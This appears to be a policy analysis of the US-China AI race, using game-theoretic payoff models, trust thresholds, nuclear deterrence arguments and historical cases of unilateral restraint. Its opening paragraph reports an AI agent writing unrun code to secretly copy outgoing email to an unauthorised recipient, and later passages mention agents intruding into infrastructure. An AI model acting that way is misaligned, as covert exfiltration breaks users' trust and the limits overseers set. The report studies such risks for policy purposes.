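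Another disclosure gives reason to doubt the assumption, made in some models, that a careful developer's system is safe. On 18 November, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had written, but never run, programs that would have secretly copied outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to help its models resist hidden instructions planted in what they read. If so, a safety measure produced a new kind of misbehaviour, and a state can't assume that spending longer on precautions will reduce its risk to zero.

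We can learn more from the incidents about when the danger begins. The company that owned the July agents was still testing them, and their main model was an unreleased prototype. Similarly, a state that plans to race but to abandon its project if its rival finishes first would be testing advanced prototypes until it lost. Any of those tests could go wrong before there was a winner to contain the damage, even though in theory the plan makes k zero, because the loser never completes a system.

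## How much a state gains by deploying first

If the loser's system is as dangerous as the winner's, a state whose rival is building does better to hold back once the risk from its own system exceeds W/D, where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a disaster. The value of winning therefore matters as much as the harm from a disaster. A government that doubles its estimate of W, with D unchanged, will accept twice the risk.

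W has so far stood for two things, what a victory brings the winner and what it costs the loser. These may differ, so let G be the gain from winning and L the loss from a rival's victory. A state that holds back while its rival builds expects −(1 − p)L − pD. If it builds too, both systems stay under control with probability (1 − p)², and it then has an even chance of G or −L. Otherwise it loses D. Holding back is better if

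p > (G + L)/(2D + G − L)

When G and L both equal W, this limit is the familiar W/D. If the rival holds back, the break-even rule gives a limit of G/(G + D). The table shows both limits for D = 9.

| What the government expects | G | L | Builds against a cautious rival if p is below | Builds against a builder if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victory and defeat matter equally | 1 | 1 | 10% | 11% |
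| Defeat does no harm | 1 | 0 | 10% | 5% |
| Victory only prevents defeat | 0 | 1 | 0% | 6% |
| Defeat is five times as bad as victory is good | 1 | 5 | 10% | 43% |
| Defeat is as bad as disaster | 1 | 9 | 10% | 100% |

Fear of defeat gives a state a reason to build only once its rival builds, but it can then justify almost any risk. The bottom row matches Katzke and Futerman's view that coming second is as bad as extinction. Two governments that want only to avoid defeat have no reason to start a race, though each would join one if the risk were below 6%. If defeat does no harm and the risk is between 5% and 10%, each state would build only if the other did not.

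### The case for a large prize

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case that a state gains a great deal by deploying first in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series that reportedly influenced officials in Washington. He wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the free world's survival would be at stake. He also feared that it could make totalitarian rule permanent, so in his view both G and L are enormous.

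*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lays out the reasoning behind this view before arguing against it. AI that can do most human work would also do AI research, so each generation of systems would speed up the next, and a small lead could quickly become a huge one. The leader would turn that lead into economic and technological superiority, then military superiority, and finally a decisive strategic advantage. Nick Bostrom defined this as a lead large enough for complete world domination. Some analysts expect such a state to find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build an impenetrable missile shield.

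Many people with influence over AI have made parts of this argument. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching advanced AI first. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI, and the White House's action plan of July 2025 called winning the race "imperative". But Amodei's call for a slowdown in 2026 shows that someone can believe the gains from being first are large and still not want to rush.

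Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, accept that America might acquire powerful AI well before anyone else, because a small initial lead may compound. But they think it is unclear whether any state could gain a decisive advantage, since it would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could bear. That would be very hard to do against a nuclear-armed rival.

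### Why nuclear weapons may limit the prize

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon doubts that any AI could let one nuclear power conquer another, even if it brought spectacular economic growth. Before nuclear weapons, a state could not destroy an enemy's cities until it had defeated the enemy's army, so a larger economy and army gave it security. A nuclear state can destroy cities without winning any battle first. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet America cannot safely invade it, and America's thousands of extra warheads have not helped to make North Korea give up its weapons.

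To escape this situation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads, and destroy them all at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody can rehearse the operation. Fearon gives no figures, but if 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9% chance of success, the chance of them all succeeding would be only 37%. The defender can add decoys or move its forces at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict. A cyberattack might disable the defender's command systems for a while, but the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered.

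A perfect shield has similar problems. Missiles that change course unpredictably can overwhelm it, and a rival could avoid it by smuggling small bombs into the country, as criminals smuggle drugs, or by hiding them on the seabed. American missile defences appear to have encouraged Russia to develop Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range.

Fearon accepts that AI could still bring military gains. Using it first might let a state capture territory its opponent did not consider vital, or help China disable American forces in the opening stage of an attack on Taiwan. It might also let a state break into an enemy's military networks and protect its own, at least until the enemy caught up. These gains are real but much smaller than world domination. A conflict between nuclear states resembles an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a state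 that cares more about the disputed territory can hold out against a stronger one.

He also responds to people who imagine an AI that could do anything the laws of physics allow, including brainwashing foreign leaders. He argues that nobody could safely trust even their own government with such a machine, so the sensible response would be to destroy all work on it everywhere rather than race to own it.

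In their later paper with Matthew Rendall, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that Fearon seems to discount superintelligence because it is hard to conceive of, when something can be hard to imagine and still be likely. People once could not have imagined viruses, but biological weapons turned out to be a real danger. Speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas discussing how humans might defeat them. This is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence will survive, but a poor reason to race, because a government that cannot predict what a superintelligence could do to its enemies also cannot predict whether it could control one.

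Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act as independent agents and threaten global security. His argument therefore reduces G and L but leaves p and D unchanged. For the United States and China, whose nuclear forces protect them, this strengthens the case for caution. If a government cut both G and L from 1 to 0.2, the risk above which it would hold back while its rival was building would fall from 11% to about 2%. A country without nuclear weapons or a reliable nuclear ally would have less reason to lower its estimate of L.

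### How large a lead would have to be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They suggest that no single improvement in AI may be enough for dominance, and that a state might need, say, level 30 AI when its rival has reached only level 15. They give several reasons to doubt that anyone could get so far ahead. More computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, and a follower can train its models on answers from the leader's models. A rival can also steal the leader's model. Observers generally rate AI companies' security at two or three on a five-level scale, where five means keeping out the most capable states. If theft fails, the rival may resort to sabotage or missile strikes on data centres.

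If AI began to improve itself rapidly, a state might still gain a huge lead. But the lead would give it a decisive advantage only if it kept control of its systems, which is harder when capabilities grow that fast. Suppose a sudden leap doubled both G and L from 1 to 2 while D stayed at 9. The highest risk a state should accept against a builder would rise from 11% to 22%. But if the same leap raised the actual risk of losing control from 10% to 30%, the state should now hold back.

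Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express these doubts as payoffs. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 for racing alone, 3 if both sides hold back, 2 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. They lower the payoff for a joint race to 1 because of the added dangers of racing, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because of doubts that the winner would gain dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it is still weakly dominant. Racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back (3 against 3) and better if the rival races (1 against 0), so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would race.

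Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum understate their own case. If AI does not bring dominance, losing the race is also less bad, because the winner cannot subdue everyone else and the losers may catch up. They make this point in a footnote but leave the payoff for holding back alone at 0. If it were 2, holding back would be the better response to a rival that races. They observe in another footnote that extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. If that pushed the payoff for a joint race below 0, holding back would again be the better response. They still take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they don't think any rival is.

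### Income on the way to the prize

States can earn money from AI throughout a race, while military dominance would come at the end. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could be worth $17 trillion to $26 trillion a year to the world. Most of that does not depend on coming first, since countries that adopt the technology later also benefit. But a country that develops AI faster may earn more in the meantime, and this can keep a race going even if the prospect of military dominance would not justify it.

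The RAND model shows this when the countries play in rounds. In each round AGI may arrive, which ends the game with the payoffs described earlier. If it doesn't arrive, each country collects an interim return. The return is C for each if both are cautious and D for each if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets F and the cautious country gets E. (This D is an income and has nothing to do with the disaster loss.) Let n be the chance that a round passes without AGI, and suppose each country chooses its pace once and keeps to it. Accelerating against a cautious rival is then the better choice if

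F − C > ((1 − n)/n) × (c − (0.5 − x)(A − B))

In the earlier example, accelerating raised a country's expected prize by 1.6. When the shared harm c was 3, the country therefore lost 1.4 by accelerating against a cautious rival, and joint caution was stable. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, an extra income of 0.16 a round is enough to make accelerating worthwhile. That is small beside the prize of 10 for coming first, but on average nine rounds pass before AGI arrives, so it adds up to about 1.4. If the chance is 1% a round, an extra income of about 0.014 is enough. Ordinary profits therefore outweigh the danger more easily when it seems further away. With c = 100 and a 10% chance of AGI each round, however, the extra income would have to be about 10.9 a round, which is more than the prize itself.

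Interim returns can also favour caution. Abraham and colleagues put no limits on the four returns, and with n = 0.9 a country does better to stay cautious against a racing rival if E is more than 0.18 above D. This contradicts their claim that a country in any of their games will want to accelerate if it expects its rival to. E could be that far above D if a joint race meant spending heavily on data centres for little profit, while a cautious country could cheaply adopt what its rival had built. If China does care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models, it might find a slower pace profitable even without fear of losing control.

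### Who inside the state gains

The models treat a state as one person who collects the prize and suffers the disaster, but in reality the gains and losses fall on different people. Suppose a new system has a 90% chance of bringing a country $1 trillion in benefits and a 10% chance of causing $20 trillion in damage. The country should refuse the system, because it would lose $1.1 trillion on average. Suppose also that the company building the system would keep a tenth of the benefits, $100 billion, and could lose no more than its own value of $500 billion. The company would gain $40 billion on average, so it goes ahead. It would refuse only if it stood to lose more than $900 billion.

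This gap is widest for disasters that a country survives. Extinction would kill the owners too, as Matthew Barnett pointed out. Even then, decision-makers may expect more from victory than other citizens do. If the average citizen would accept up to a 10% risk to build alone, a leader or founder who expects three times as much from success, in wealth, power or fame, would accept up to 25%. Faster development also brings profits and growth while a president is in office, whereas a disaster may happen under a successor. Voters bear their full share of any disaster but gain from success only as far as it improves their wages, their health or the services they use.

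People who stand to gain privately also influence the government's estimate of how much the state would gain by deploying first. OpenAI has argued that limits on its use of copyrighted material would harm America's chances against China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the technology industry, and compares it with earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and a narrow interest in competition exaggerated foreign dangers. Some of these people probably believe what they say. The American government has also allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. This earns money for Nvidia but helps China, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that America's survival depends on its lead.

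Domestic law could align decision-makers' interests with the country's, for example by making companies liable for more of the harm they cause. A treaty would not necessarily do this.

### Counting only a country's own citizens

The harm to present citizens alone is enough to justify a great deal of caution. This matters because a government might reject all this as too generous to foreigners and future generations, on the grounds that its job is to serve its present citizens, who want growth and security.

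Shulman, who opposes an early pause by one country, and the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use to judge regulations, justifies far more spending on preventing catastrophes than governments now undertake, even without counting people not yet born. Jones's 2025 paper, on which Chevalier commented, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output to reduce a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade. Jones concluded that spending at least 1% of national income every year on reducing the risk from AI can be justified even if future generations are given no weight.

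The same method allows a rough comparison between the benefits of racing and the added risk. At the $7.5 million benchmark for an American life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth about $2,550 trillion. Adding one percentage point to the risk of extinction is therefore equivalent to losing about $25 trillion, close to a year's output. If America received a quarter of the highest estimate of AI's worldwide benefits, or about $6.4 trillion a year, a one-year delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about a quarter of a percentage point to be worthwhile. If AI could also prevent a tenth of the three million or so deaths in America each year, the delay would mean 300,000 more deaths, equivalent to another 0.09 points of risk. It would then have to reduce the risk by about a third of a point.

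These calculations have weaknesses. Economists estimate the value of a life from the small risks that people accept for higher pay or pay to avoid. Applied to a 10% risk of extinction, the same value implies that each person would pay $750,000 to remove it, which few people have. The method is more reliable for small changes in risk, but the result then depends on how much a given precaution reduces the danger, and nobody has measured that. Chevalier's work on asteroids suggests that governments do not follow such calculations even when the threat is better understood. Spending on safety research is easier to justify than slowing down, because a state can do it without necessarily giving up its lead.

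The calculation also leaves out the rival. A delay removes only the risk that a state's own system adds, and it may make defeat more likely. A government that accepts one extra percentage point of extinction risk to stay ahead is in effect valuing its lead at $25 trillion. If Fearon is right that even a state with a lead cannot conquer a nuclear power, that value has to come from trade, influence and places such as Taiwan.

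## What a state believes about its rival

A government may know how dangerous its own AI is and what victory would be worth, but it still has to judge its rival before deciding whether to be cautious. It has to estimate whether the rival will hold back, how far ahead or behind the rival is, how safe the rival's systems are, and what the rival would do if it won. Hard evidence is scarce on all of these. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, nobody can count AI the way inspectors count planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore disagree about which is ahead.

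### How much trust a state needs

In Papenhausen's model, where only the first system can cause a disaster, a state whose risk is above the break-even limit should match its rival's choice if it is sure what that choice will be. Most governments can't be sure. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* doesn't calculate how sure a state needs to be, so this report derives the threshold below from the paper's payoffs.

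Let r be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth nothing if the rival does the same and −(1 − p)W − pD if the rival builds, so on average it is worth

−(1 − r)[(1 − p)W + pD]

Building is worth (1 − p)W − pD if the rival holds back and −pD if the rival builds too, so on average it is worth

r(1 − p)W − pD

Holding back is better if

r > (1 − p)W/(pD)

The numerator is what a state gives up by holding back, which is (1 − p)W whether or not the rival builds. The denominator is the danger it avoids by holding back if the rival holds back too. The table shows how sure the state has to be that its rival will hold back before holding back is worthwhile.

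| Risk (p) | Trust needed if D = 9W | Trust needed if D = 99W |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | no amount is enough | 19% |
| 10% | 100% | 9% |
| 20% | 44% | 4% |
| 50% | 11% | 1% |

A small change in the estimated risk matters a lot near the limit. Two governments with the same intelligence about a rival could choose differently because one puts the risk at 12% and needs to be 81% sure that the rival will hold back, while the other puts it at 20% and needs to be only 44% sure. A government that thinks disaster is 99 times as bad as winning is good needs very little trust in its rival. At a risk of 20%, it should hold back if it sees at least a 5% chance that its rival will too.

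The other beliefs about the rival also change the threshold. The next table varies one belief at a time, with p fixed at 20% and D at 9W.

| What the state believes | Trust needed |
|---|---|
| The two states are evenly matched and equally safe, and defeat is as bad as victory is good | 44% |
| It would win a joint race 90% of the time | 59% |
| It would win a joint race 10% of the time | 14% |
| The rival's system has a 40% risk | 62% |
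| The rival's system has a 10% risk | 29% |
| The rival's victory would do it no harm | 29% |
| The rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster | 80% |

A state that is well ahead needs more trust in its rival before it will halt, because halting gives up a likely victory. But in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a lead makes a state more willing to pause, because pausing in that paper means working more carefully. A state that believes its rival is far behind therefore has more reason to slow development than to halt it completely.

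A dangerous rival raises the threshold because building gives the state a chance to beat the rival's more dangerous system. This reason is much weaker if the loser's system can also cause a disaster. If the loser's system is half as dangerous as the winner's (k = 0.5), the 44% in the top row falls to 7%.

The last two rows concern what the rival would do if it won. A reader of Papenhausen's post argued that a winner probably wouldn't wipe out the losing side, and that most people in charge of a superintelligence would produce a good future in the long run. But the reader also thought the winner's political enemies would fare worst in the short term. If so, leaders have more to fear than their citizens from a rival's victory, and will demand more trust before they hold back. Katzke and Futerman's imagined officials, who consider defeat as bad as extinction and see a 10% risk in their own system,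 would have to be 82% sure of China before holding back.

A state's trust also depends on what it thinks the rival believes. Suppose both governments put the risk at 20%, so each needs to be 44% sure that the other will hold back. If each sees a 60% chance that the other's leaders consider the danger trivial and will build regardless, it can be at most 40% sure. Both governments then build, and each expects to lose 1.8W in a race that neither wanted. If either had known how worried the other was, both could have held back. A government that hides its fear of its own AI, perhaps to avoid looking weak, makes this outcome more likely.

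### Whether more information helps

A state can find it easier to hold back when it learns about its rival's worries. Learning about the rival's progress can make it harder, as Armstrong and colleagues found for frontrunners with a close competitor.

Learning more about a rival could make a state more or less cautious, depending on how large the gap between them turns out to be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* suggests that uncertainty about the technology may restrain a frontrunner that would race if it were confident of the outcome, but its formulas give a more mixed answer. Suppose the rival is racing and the winner's advantage is 1. If the frontrunner's lead is 0.1, halving the uncertainty σ from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the loss from disaster at which it would pause from 4.3 to 11.9. If its lead is 0.2, the same change lowers that loss from 1.4 to about 0.9. Racing gives the laggard a boost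 of 0.15, which is enough to overcome the smaller lead but not the larger one, and less uncertainty makes either result more likely. The model's uncertainty concerns the technology, not the rival, but news about a rival's progress could have the same effect. A government could be more careful if it learned that its rival was far behind, but would have a reason to hurry if it learned that the race was close.

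News of a gap also affects the state that is behind, and some of its reaction may not be strategic. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is an experimental study whose title gives its main result. Governments deliberate more than people in an experiment, so the study is only weak evidence that a state that advertises its lead may make its rival more reckless.

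When states can't reliably tell whether a rival has stopped, they can end up in what *Racing to Ruin* describes as a war of attrition, in which each side keeps going and waits for the other to give up.

### What officials in Beijing and Washington say

Chinese leaders publicly accept that AI could escape control. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for shared rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should guard against safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

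These statements are weak evidence of what China will do. A country that is behind benefits when the leader slows down, so Chinese officials would have a reason to call for common rules even if they thought the danger was small. A government can also promise to keep humans in control while building the most powerful systems it can.

Rendall and colleagues go further in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, claiming that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They urge the United States to improve safety, both alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. A reader commenting on *The Selfish Moratorium*, a piece by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, made a similar case, citing China's current five-year plan and documents from technical committees at its industry ministry. The reader described the race as mostly an American idea and said China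 wanted to spread cheap models widely and build AI into machines for industry and social work.

American officials and many journalists see it differently. Trump says America is winning the race, and a Reuters report in The Standard, *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*, described both countries as racing to build superior models. The two views are partly compatible, because China could compete hard for better models and wider use without aiming at superintelligence. The trust threshold depends on the chance of a Chinese superintelligence.

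If China isn't pursuing superintelligence, the reason matters too. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has seen one. Officials who think this way have no reason to race or to fear losing control. Their restraint would end once something convinced them that superintelligence was possible, and an American project close to success might do that.

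Trump's position has been unclear. When he and Xi met at the White House in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA reported that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called AI "almost completely good", though with some bad elements that needed watching. The same day, he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted reasonable safety rules.

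Officials also disagree about what follows from America's lead. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was explaining why Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia chips they could buy under licence. His estimate covers hardware, and a country can be much closer in AI models than in chips if its developers copy foreign models or rent computing power abroad. The American government evidently worries about such renting, because it tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips four days before Bessent spoke.

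Bessent wants to protect the lead because he regards it as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. But if China is years behind, the trust threshold favours caution, because in the model a rival that can't finish in time is equivalent to one that holds back. Suppose China is certain to try to build superintelligence but has only a 20% chance of succeeding during a temporary American halt. American officials can then be 80% sure that nobody will build it during the halt, well above the 59% that a strong frontrunner needs at a risk of 20%.

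Shulman would reply that the halt still uses up time that America will need for safety work later. That is a good argument against a long halt now, but it does not apply to extra precautions that use up little of the lead, and it does not explain a general reluctance to add guardrails. Trump's description of the technology as almost completely good suggests a simpler explanation, that he thinks the risk is too low for his trust in China to matter.

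### The talks between the two governments

The United States and China have been talking about AI safety since the middle of 2026, which could give each government better evidence about the other. Their presidents agreed on new talks in Beijing in May. In July, former American officials argued that such talks would help Washington learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the first session took place during trade consultations in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

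At the White House later that month, the two presidents established a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel to communicate about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one replaces "AI" with "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers. The White House promised another exchange by November.

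The Shenzhen summit appears to have been that exchange. Beforehand, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods of testing advanced models before release. Afterwards, both governments promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. The unwritten understanding on human control of military AI is also vague, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it. The presidents were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

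Even if the talks succeed, they address only some of what each state needs to know. Sharing test methods would show how each side looks for dangerous behaviour, and might make both countries' systems safer. The incident channel could keep a state from mistaking an AI agent's intrusion into sensitive infrastructure for a deliberate attack. But in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked how either government would convince the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate, and the investor Stephen Wu asked what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the line.

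A government can't learn from any of this whether its rival is holding back. To know that, it would need some agreement on what holding back means and a way to check it, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, considers an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Chan also thinks Trump finds it easier to approve the talks because he is confident in America's lead. If Chan is right, news that China was catching up could endanger the talks when they were most needed.

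### When the two states disagree about the danger

Suppose one government thinks any superintelligence has a 30% chance of escaping control, and its rival thinks the chance is 5%. Both consider disaster nine times as bad as winning is good, so building alone is worthwhile only if the risk is below 10%. The confident state will therefore build regardless of what the careful one does. The careful state knows this, so it can't trust its rival to hold back.

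If only the first system can cause a disaster, the careful state should race too, because it expects to lose 2.7W in a joint race and 3.4W if it holds back. If the loser's system is just as dangerous as the winner's, its expected loss in a joint race rises to about 4.6W, so it should hold back alone. Given its estimate of 30%, holding back becomes the better choice once the loser's system is more than about 37% as dangerous as the winner's.

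The careful state has an easier choice if restraint means working more slowly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a frontrunner with a lead of 0.1 that considers disaster five times as bad as a safe win is good. The laggard considers disaster only as bad as a safe win is good, and it races. If the frontrunner races too, the risk of disaster is 15%. If it takes full precautions, the risk falls to about 9% and it still has a 38% chance of winning, so by its own values it does slightly better than by racing. A laggard with the same fears would have to race, because full precautions would reduce its small chance of winning too much.

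The careful state should also ask why its rival is so confident. The rival may have better methods of control, which would make its system safer and its victory less alarming, or it may have looked less hard for problems. If the careful state can't tell, it might put the risk at 17.5%, halfway between the two estimates. It should then hold back alone only if the loser's system is at least 63% as dangerous as the winner's.

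Disagreement is more dangerous when each government trusts its own engineers and doubts the other's. If each sees a 5% risk in its own system and a 30% risk in its rival's, both will build, whether or not the loser's system can cause harm. If the true risk is 30% for both, the chance of disaster is 30% when only the first system can cause one and 51% when either system can, assuming the risks are independent. If Shulman is right about how leaders see their competitors, this case is common.

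A careful state can gain a great deal by changing its rival's mind about the danger. If evidence of misbehaving AI raised the confident state's estimate from 5% to 15%, that state would no longer build whatever its rival did, and both would do better if they both held back. But the confident state would still need to be 63% sure that the careful state would hold back before doing so itself, while the careful state would need to be only 26% sure of the confident state. The careful state can therefore take the risk of moving first and provide most of the reassurance. Warnings alone may not be enough, since a state that wanted to slow its rival down would issue them even if it didn't believe them. Precautions that visibly slowed its own work or cost it money would be more convincing.

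## When states and companies have held back without an agreement

Precautions that require a sacrifice may reassure a rival, but some government has to be willing to take them first. Governments have held back on their own before, usually for reasons that had little to do with reassuring rivals, and two American AI companies did so in 2026. How far these cases support unilateral caution depends on how much each actor reduced the danger to itself, how much it gave up, and what its rivals did.

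### Nuclear accidents

For most of the 1960s, the US Air Force kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that a surprise attack could not destroy all its bombers on the ground. In these weapons, high explosives surrounded the nuclear material, so a crash could spread deadly plutonium even without a nuclear explosion, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents.

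Officials knew about the danger before the worst accidents. When President Eisenhower gave the British prime minister an optimistic account of weapons safety, Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, pointed out that it would not apply to the new weapons. He predicted that a crash could scatter plutonium, according to documents from the National Security Archive. The air force flew the weapons anyway, and bombers carrying them crashed in North Carolina in 1961 and in Spain in 1966. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* reports that several accidents in this period nearly caused a nuclear explosion. The United States ended the flights in January 1968, the day after a bomber with four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland.

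The political scientist Scott Sagan studied this record in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near-catastrophes. He argued that organisations running complicated, fast-moving systems should expect serious accidents, and that secrecy and the wish to avoid blame stopped the military learning from them.

The government also had a poor idea of the risk from its own weapons. Weapons designers usually put the chance of an accidental detonation at one in a million, often without specifying whether they meant one weapon or a whole weapon system, or one year or a whole service life. If they meant each weapon each year, the roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons America had in the late 1960s would have carried a 3% chance of an accidental detonation each year, or about 26% over a decade. If the figure covered all the weapons for as long as they were in service, the danger was negligible.

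The crash at Thule was not much worse than the one in Spain, so the danger alone doesn't explain why America stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on alert when it did. By 1968, it had about 1,000 land-based missiles and more than 600 on submarines, so it could retaliate without bombers in the air. In terms of the earlier models, the value of the flights (W) had fallen while their danger stayed much the same. The Soviet Union promised nothing in return, and America didn't need it to, because ending the flights reduced the risk of an accident with an American bomb whatever Moscow did.

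The United States also acted without an agreement when it put coded locks on its own nuclear weapons. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered the locks for weapons stationed in Europe, so that nobody could set one off without a code from higher command. This meant accepting a small risk that a weapon would not be ready in time.

An agreement did follow in 1971, when each superpower promised to maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidents as it saw fit. Such loose terms make sense if both sides already want to avoid accidents. The agreement also required each side to warn the other about unexplained incidents that might start a war, and neither could have set up mutual warnings alone. None of these measures reduced the number of weapons, so this example is about handling weapons carefully, and it tells us little about whether a state would give one up altogether.

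### Biological weapons

In November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for a treaty, and America destroyed its stocks over the next few years. Nixon warned that these weapons could have uncontrollable effects and might start epidemics around the world, so part of the danger came from America's own arsenal.

He gave up little, however, because America could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Officials also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

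The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The convention had no inspections to catch this, and some Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Abraham and colleagues, in their RAND report, cite the convention as an example of mutual restraint between rivals, but for two decades the restraint came mostly from the United States.

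America's decision to give up biological weapons still looks right. When President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet biological weapons programme had existed, America did not restart its own. It had held back while its rival kept building weapons and had no reason to regret it, as in the harmony game. A nuclear-armed state that gave up superintelligence would have a similar safeguard if Fearon is right that nuclear weapons would still protect it from conquest.

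A weapon's danger to its own country does not deter a government that can ignore the victims, and the Soviet biological weapons programme is an example. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed tainted meat. The programme plainly endangered Soviet citizens, but it continued because the people who ran it did not bear the harm and secrecy protected them from blame.

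### Ozone and climate

The clearest calculation of what a state gains by acting alone comes from environmental policy. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in spray cans and refrigerators, damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC use by half. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2007) gives the American government's estimates from that time of what the treaty was worth to the United States, and what the same cuts would have been worth if the United States had made them alone. The figures are in 1985 dollars.

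| | No cuts | America cuts alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to America | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Cost to America | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

Cutting CFCs alone would have brought America benefits worth an estimated 65 times the cost, mainly by preventing skin cancer and cataracts. Officials could have overestimated the benefits sixtyfold and the cuts would still have paid for themselves. The estimates don't cover the case in which every country but America cut CFCs, but at a cost of $21 billion, American cuts would almost certainly have been worthwhile then too. Sunstein concludes that the ozone problem was never a prisoner's dilemma, because America had no incentive to cheat.

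The United States began cutting its use of CFCs without a treaty. In the mid-1970s, it accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use. Consumers who heard about the danger to the ozone layer cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the government banned CFCs in most of them, at little cost.

Other governments didn't follow for years. European officials doubted the science, and Britain wanted to protect the exports of Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the world's largest CFC producers. Europe overtook America as the main source of CFCs. By 1982, some American delegates to the international talks regretted the ban, because the evidence of harm seemed weaker than it had in 1977. In 1985, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and the case for cuts became much harder to dismiss.

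America had good reason to cut its use of CFCs alone, but a treaty was worth an extra $2.2 trillion to it. Use of CFCs was growing in developing countries, and unless those countries cut back too, American cuts would have made almost no difference to the ozone layer by 2100. Some governments would make large cuts only if others did. Poorer countries also wanted money, so the treaty created a fund that began with $400 million. It also included trade sanctions against countries that broke the rules.

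The same kind of calculation discouraged action on climate change. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required wealthy countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Prominent studies suggested that America would spend a great deal and gain little if it complied alone, and some found that it would lose even if every party complied. America refused to ratify the treaty. Sunstein argues that American officials believed the treaty was a bad deal and acted on that belief. He does not endorse the studies, and he thinks a better-designed climate agreement would benefit the world.

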